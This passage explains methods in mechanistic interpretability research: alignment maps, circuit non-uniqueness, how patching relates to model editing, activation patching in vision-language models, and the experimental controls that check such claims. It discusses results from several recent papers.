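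An alignment map translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, as the learned rotation does in DAS. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can distinguish the inputs and carry out the algorithm itself. In an experiment on language models with random weights, such maps achieved 100% success on the task of choosing between two names.

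Linear maps, including the rotations that Lepori and colleagues used for colour and shape, do not have this problem, but they assume that the network stores the property linearly, which may be false. A network with random weights is a useful baseline, since a map that succeeds there is too flexible to reveal what training produced. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for perfect success became simpler as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may provide some evidence about what training produced.

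Pruning has a related weakness, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate with six components whose outputs a network combines by XOR:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | 0 |

The full network outputs x₂, because the contributions of v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do those of v₄ and v₅. The circuit {v₁} gives the same output, and so does {v₂, v₄}, which shares no component with it. A search that removes one component at a time would drop v₆ and then stop with five components, since removing any one of those changes the output. It would therefore miss the circuit {v₁}. Searches that prune single edges, such as Vi-CD, can stop too early in the same way.

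Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's over a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. They applied this to small vision networks, where circuits chosen from sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes. Such a proof rules out failures between the tested images, but {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} could both pass verification.

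*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also provides evidence from pretrained language models, using questions that require two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model's original answer had been uncertain.

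*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two faithful circuits in one model share few edges. Vi-CD's repeated searches produced circuits that overlapped much more, but the searches all used the same pruning rule and did not look for alternatives. A search that penalised edges already found would better test whether alternatives exist.

Results can also differ between networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that tracked with 100% accuracy whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest successful circuit had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1. This supports the earlier caution about the layers in Huang and Chang's single counting network.

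Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical reply that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being unique. If the aim is to block typographic attacks, it matters little that a different circuit would also have worked. But an experiment would have to exclude other circuits to support the claim that CLIP reads words through particular connections.

### Finding an effect and choosing where to edit

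Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing partly to decide which weights to edit when changing a fact stored in GPT. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this use in 2023 and found that the size of a layer's tracing effect hardly predicted how well an edit to that layer worked. The tracing effect can still be real, because restoring an activation supplies a finished result for one input, while an edit has to change how the network computes that result. An edit can make that change at a much earlier point than where the result appears.

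In a related test, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*) showed vision-language models altered pictures, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. Some models answered "yellow". The researchers decoded a provisional answer from the last token at each layer and noted where "blue" overtook "yellow" and stayed ahead. To encourage correct answers, they then added, at various layers, the average activation difference between altered and ordinary pictures.

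In InternVL2, this form of steering worked best far from the layer where the decision appeared. Adding the difference at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 points, from 83.6%, a net gain of ten correct answers on 293 test images. The gain was 2.4 points at layers 6 and 13, zero at layer 19, and 0.3 points, or one answer, at layer 26, which the paper treats as the crossover layer. The contrast was weaker in LLaVA-1.5, where the same form of steering worked best at layer 12 and the average crossover was at 13.5.

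This experiment compares decoding with editing, so it does not directly test whether patching finds good places to edit. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched the crossover layer, but their main test replaced every token there, and a whole-layer swap cannot distinguish that layer from the others.

In Wang and Lu's experiments on bird backgrounds, patching helped to choose which layer to edit, but the edit and the patch were nearly the same operation. A patching map is less likely to predict the success of an edit that works differently, such as changing weights or adding a fixed direction.

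An edit can change a model's behavior without showing where the mechanism is. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied language models that infer from examples whether the third item in a pattern repeats the first or the second. Without examples, Gemma 2-2B repeated the first item 1% of the time. Adding a single vector at layer 12 raised this to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also disabled nine attention heads that retrieve the answer. Intervening at layer 12 worked because later heads could use what the vector supplied.

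### When the encoder feeds a language model

Many vision-language models take the encoder's patch tokens as input, so an encoder component may strongly affect the class token but have little effect on the final answer, or vice versa.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the tokens' roles inside the language models by copying activations from the run on an ordinary yellow banana into the run on the blue one, using nine models and 100 pairs of images. Replacing all tokens changed 60% to 84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens produced 70% to 101% as many changes. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in this way, and replacing only the last token at most 1%.

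The experiment copied activations in one direction only, but replacing the text tokens is equivalent to replacing the image tokens in the opposite direction. The image tokens therefore mostly determined the outcome in both directions. This suggests that the colour reaches the answer through the image positions, but it cannot show which encoder activations put it there. By the patched layer, the image tokens had also passed through a third or more of the language model.

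Zhang (2026) reports in *Encoded but Disconnected* that information can be decodable in these models without controlling their answers. Three models had to say whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the right answer was the top prediction decoded from at least one middle layer. Yet patching whole activations in those layers corrected at most one error in 50 attempts at any layer and position.

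However, patching had little chance of succeeding in this experiment. Zhang took activations only from images whose correct answer was the opposite of the target image's, so that a patch could not transplant the right answer. When a model wrongly answers "no" to a yes/no question, the donor is therefore an image for which "no" is correct, and its activations support the mistake. Each patch also replaced only one token position, although information about the object may be spread over many image tokens. So the result does not show that the decoded information is unused. Donors with the same correct answer but a different object would give a fairer test, provided that irrelevant donors with that answer served as a control.

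The design of the combined model can also partly undo a patch. Qwen3-VL adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the image tokens in language-model layers 0, 1 and 2. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) shuffled the frames of videos, then replaced the image tokens with those from the correctly ordered run. Replacing them at the input of layer 0 fully repaired the damage in the other models. Some damage remained in Qwen3-VL because the model added features from the shuffled frames again after the patch. Restoring the tokens at all three layers repaired the rest.

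Swapping the full residual stream and checking for an exact match, as described at the start, would reveal this kind of side route. It can also reveal information that never enters the residual stream, such as the position information that some models apply again in each attention block. When Rahman reversed the frames' position indices in Qwen3-VL but left the frames themselves in order, restoring clean activations at layer 3 recovered almost nothing because the later blocks still used the reversed positions.

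One can test whether an encoder component matters to the whole system by patching it and scoring the language model's answer. Bhutani and colleagues did this for image tokens in four models. The same approach would work for attention heads, and comparing a head's effect on the answer with its effect on the encoder's class token would show how much of the effect carries over to the language model.

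### Controls for particular doubts

Replacing the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Several random sets are better than one, as the experiments on CLIP's text heads showed. In the pattern task, Wessel found that activations from chosen heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while activations from random heads left it below 1%.

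Comparing the chosen components with random ones does not show what information the chosen ones carry. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly varied between questions. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

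Replacing a component's output with noise of equal size is a stricter comparison than patching a random component that normally does little. Zhang found one attention head in InternVL3 where patching worked, although other patches had failed. Replacing its output with the donor's corrected 16 of 50 errors in a follow-up test, while patching another head in the same layer corrected none. But replacing the first head's output with random noise of the same length corrected seven errors, and replacing it with zeros corrected five, so part of the effect came from disrupting the head rather than from the donor's information.

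Choosing different donor images tests the content directly. Suppose a head seems to carry stripes, because copying its output from a zebra photograph raises the zebra score of a horse photograph. The claim predicts the following results for other donors:

| Donor image | Expected effect on the zebra score |
|---|---|
| A different zebra in another setting | Similar rise |
| A different horse | Little change |
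| A striped shirt | A rise, if the head carries stripes in general |
| A zebra with its stripes edited out | Little change |

If the second horse also raises the score, the head's effect does not depend on stripes. If the second zebra fails to raise it, the original effect may have come from something specific to the first photograph, such as the animal's position.

Wessel copied activations from prompts with opposite rules, and these pushed the same unfinished pattern towards opposite answers. Donor prompts with the same rule but entirely different words also worked. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying activations from the heads that identify the rule gave 83% accuracy whether the words in the one-example prompt matched or differed. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, different words gave only about two thirds and half, respectively, of the effect that matching words gave for the same rule. The heads in those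 two models therefore seem to carry a mixture of the rule and the particular words.

Patching in both directions helps account for backup components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in language models, the two directions interact differently with redundancy. An effect that appears with several corruptions, such as blur, an inpainted background and a matched photograph, is less likely to come from the unnatural state that any one of them creates.

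Finally, testing on held-out images guards against selecting a component because of chance features of the sample. The researcher should choose the layer, head or circuit, and any threshold, before seeing these images. How different the new images should be depends on the claim. The neurons Yavuz identified for the two-step questions kept their effect when the same question was reworded, but had much weaker effects on other questions.
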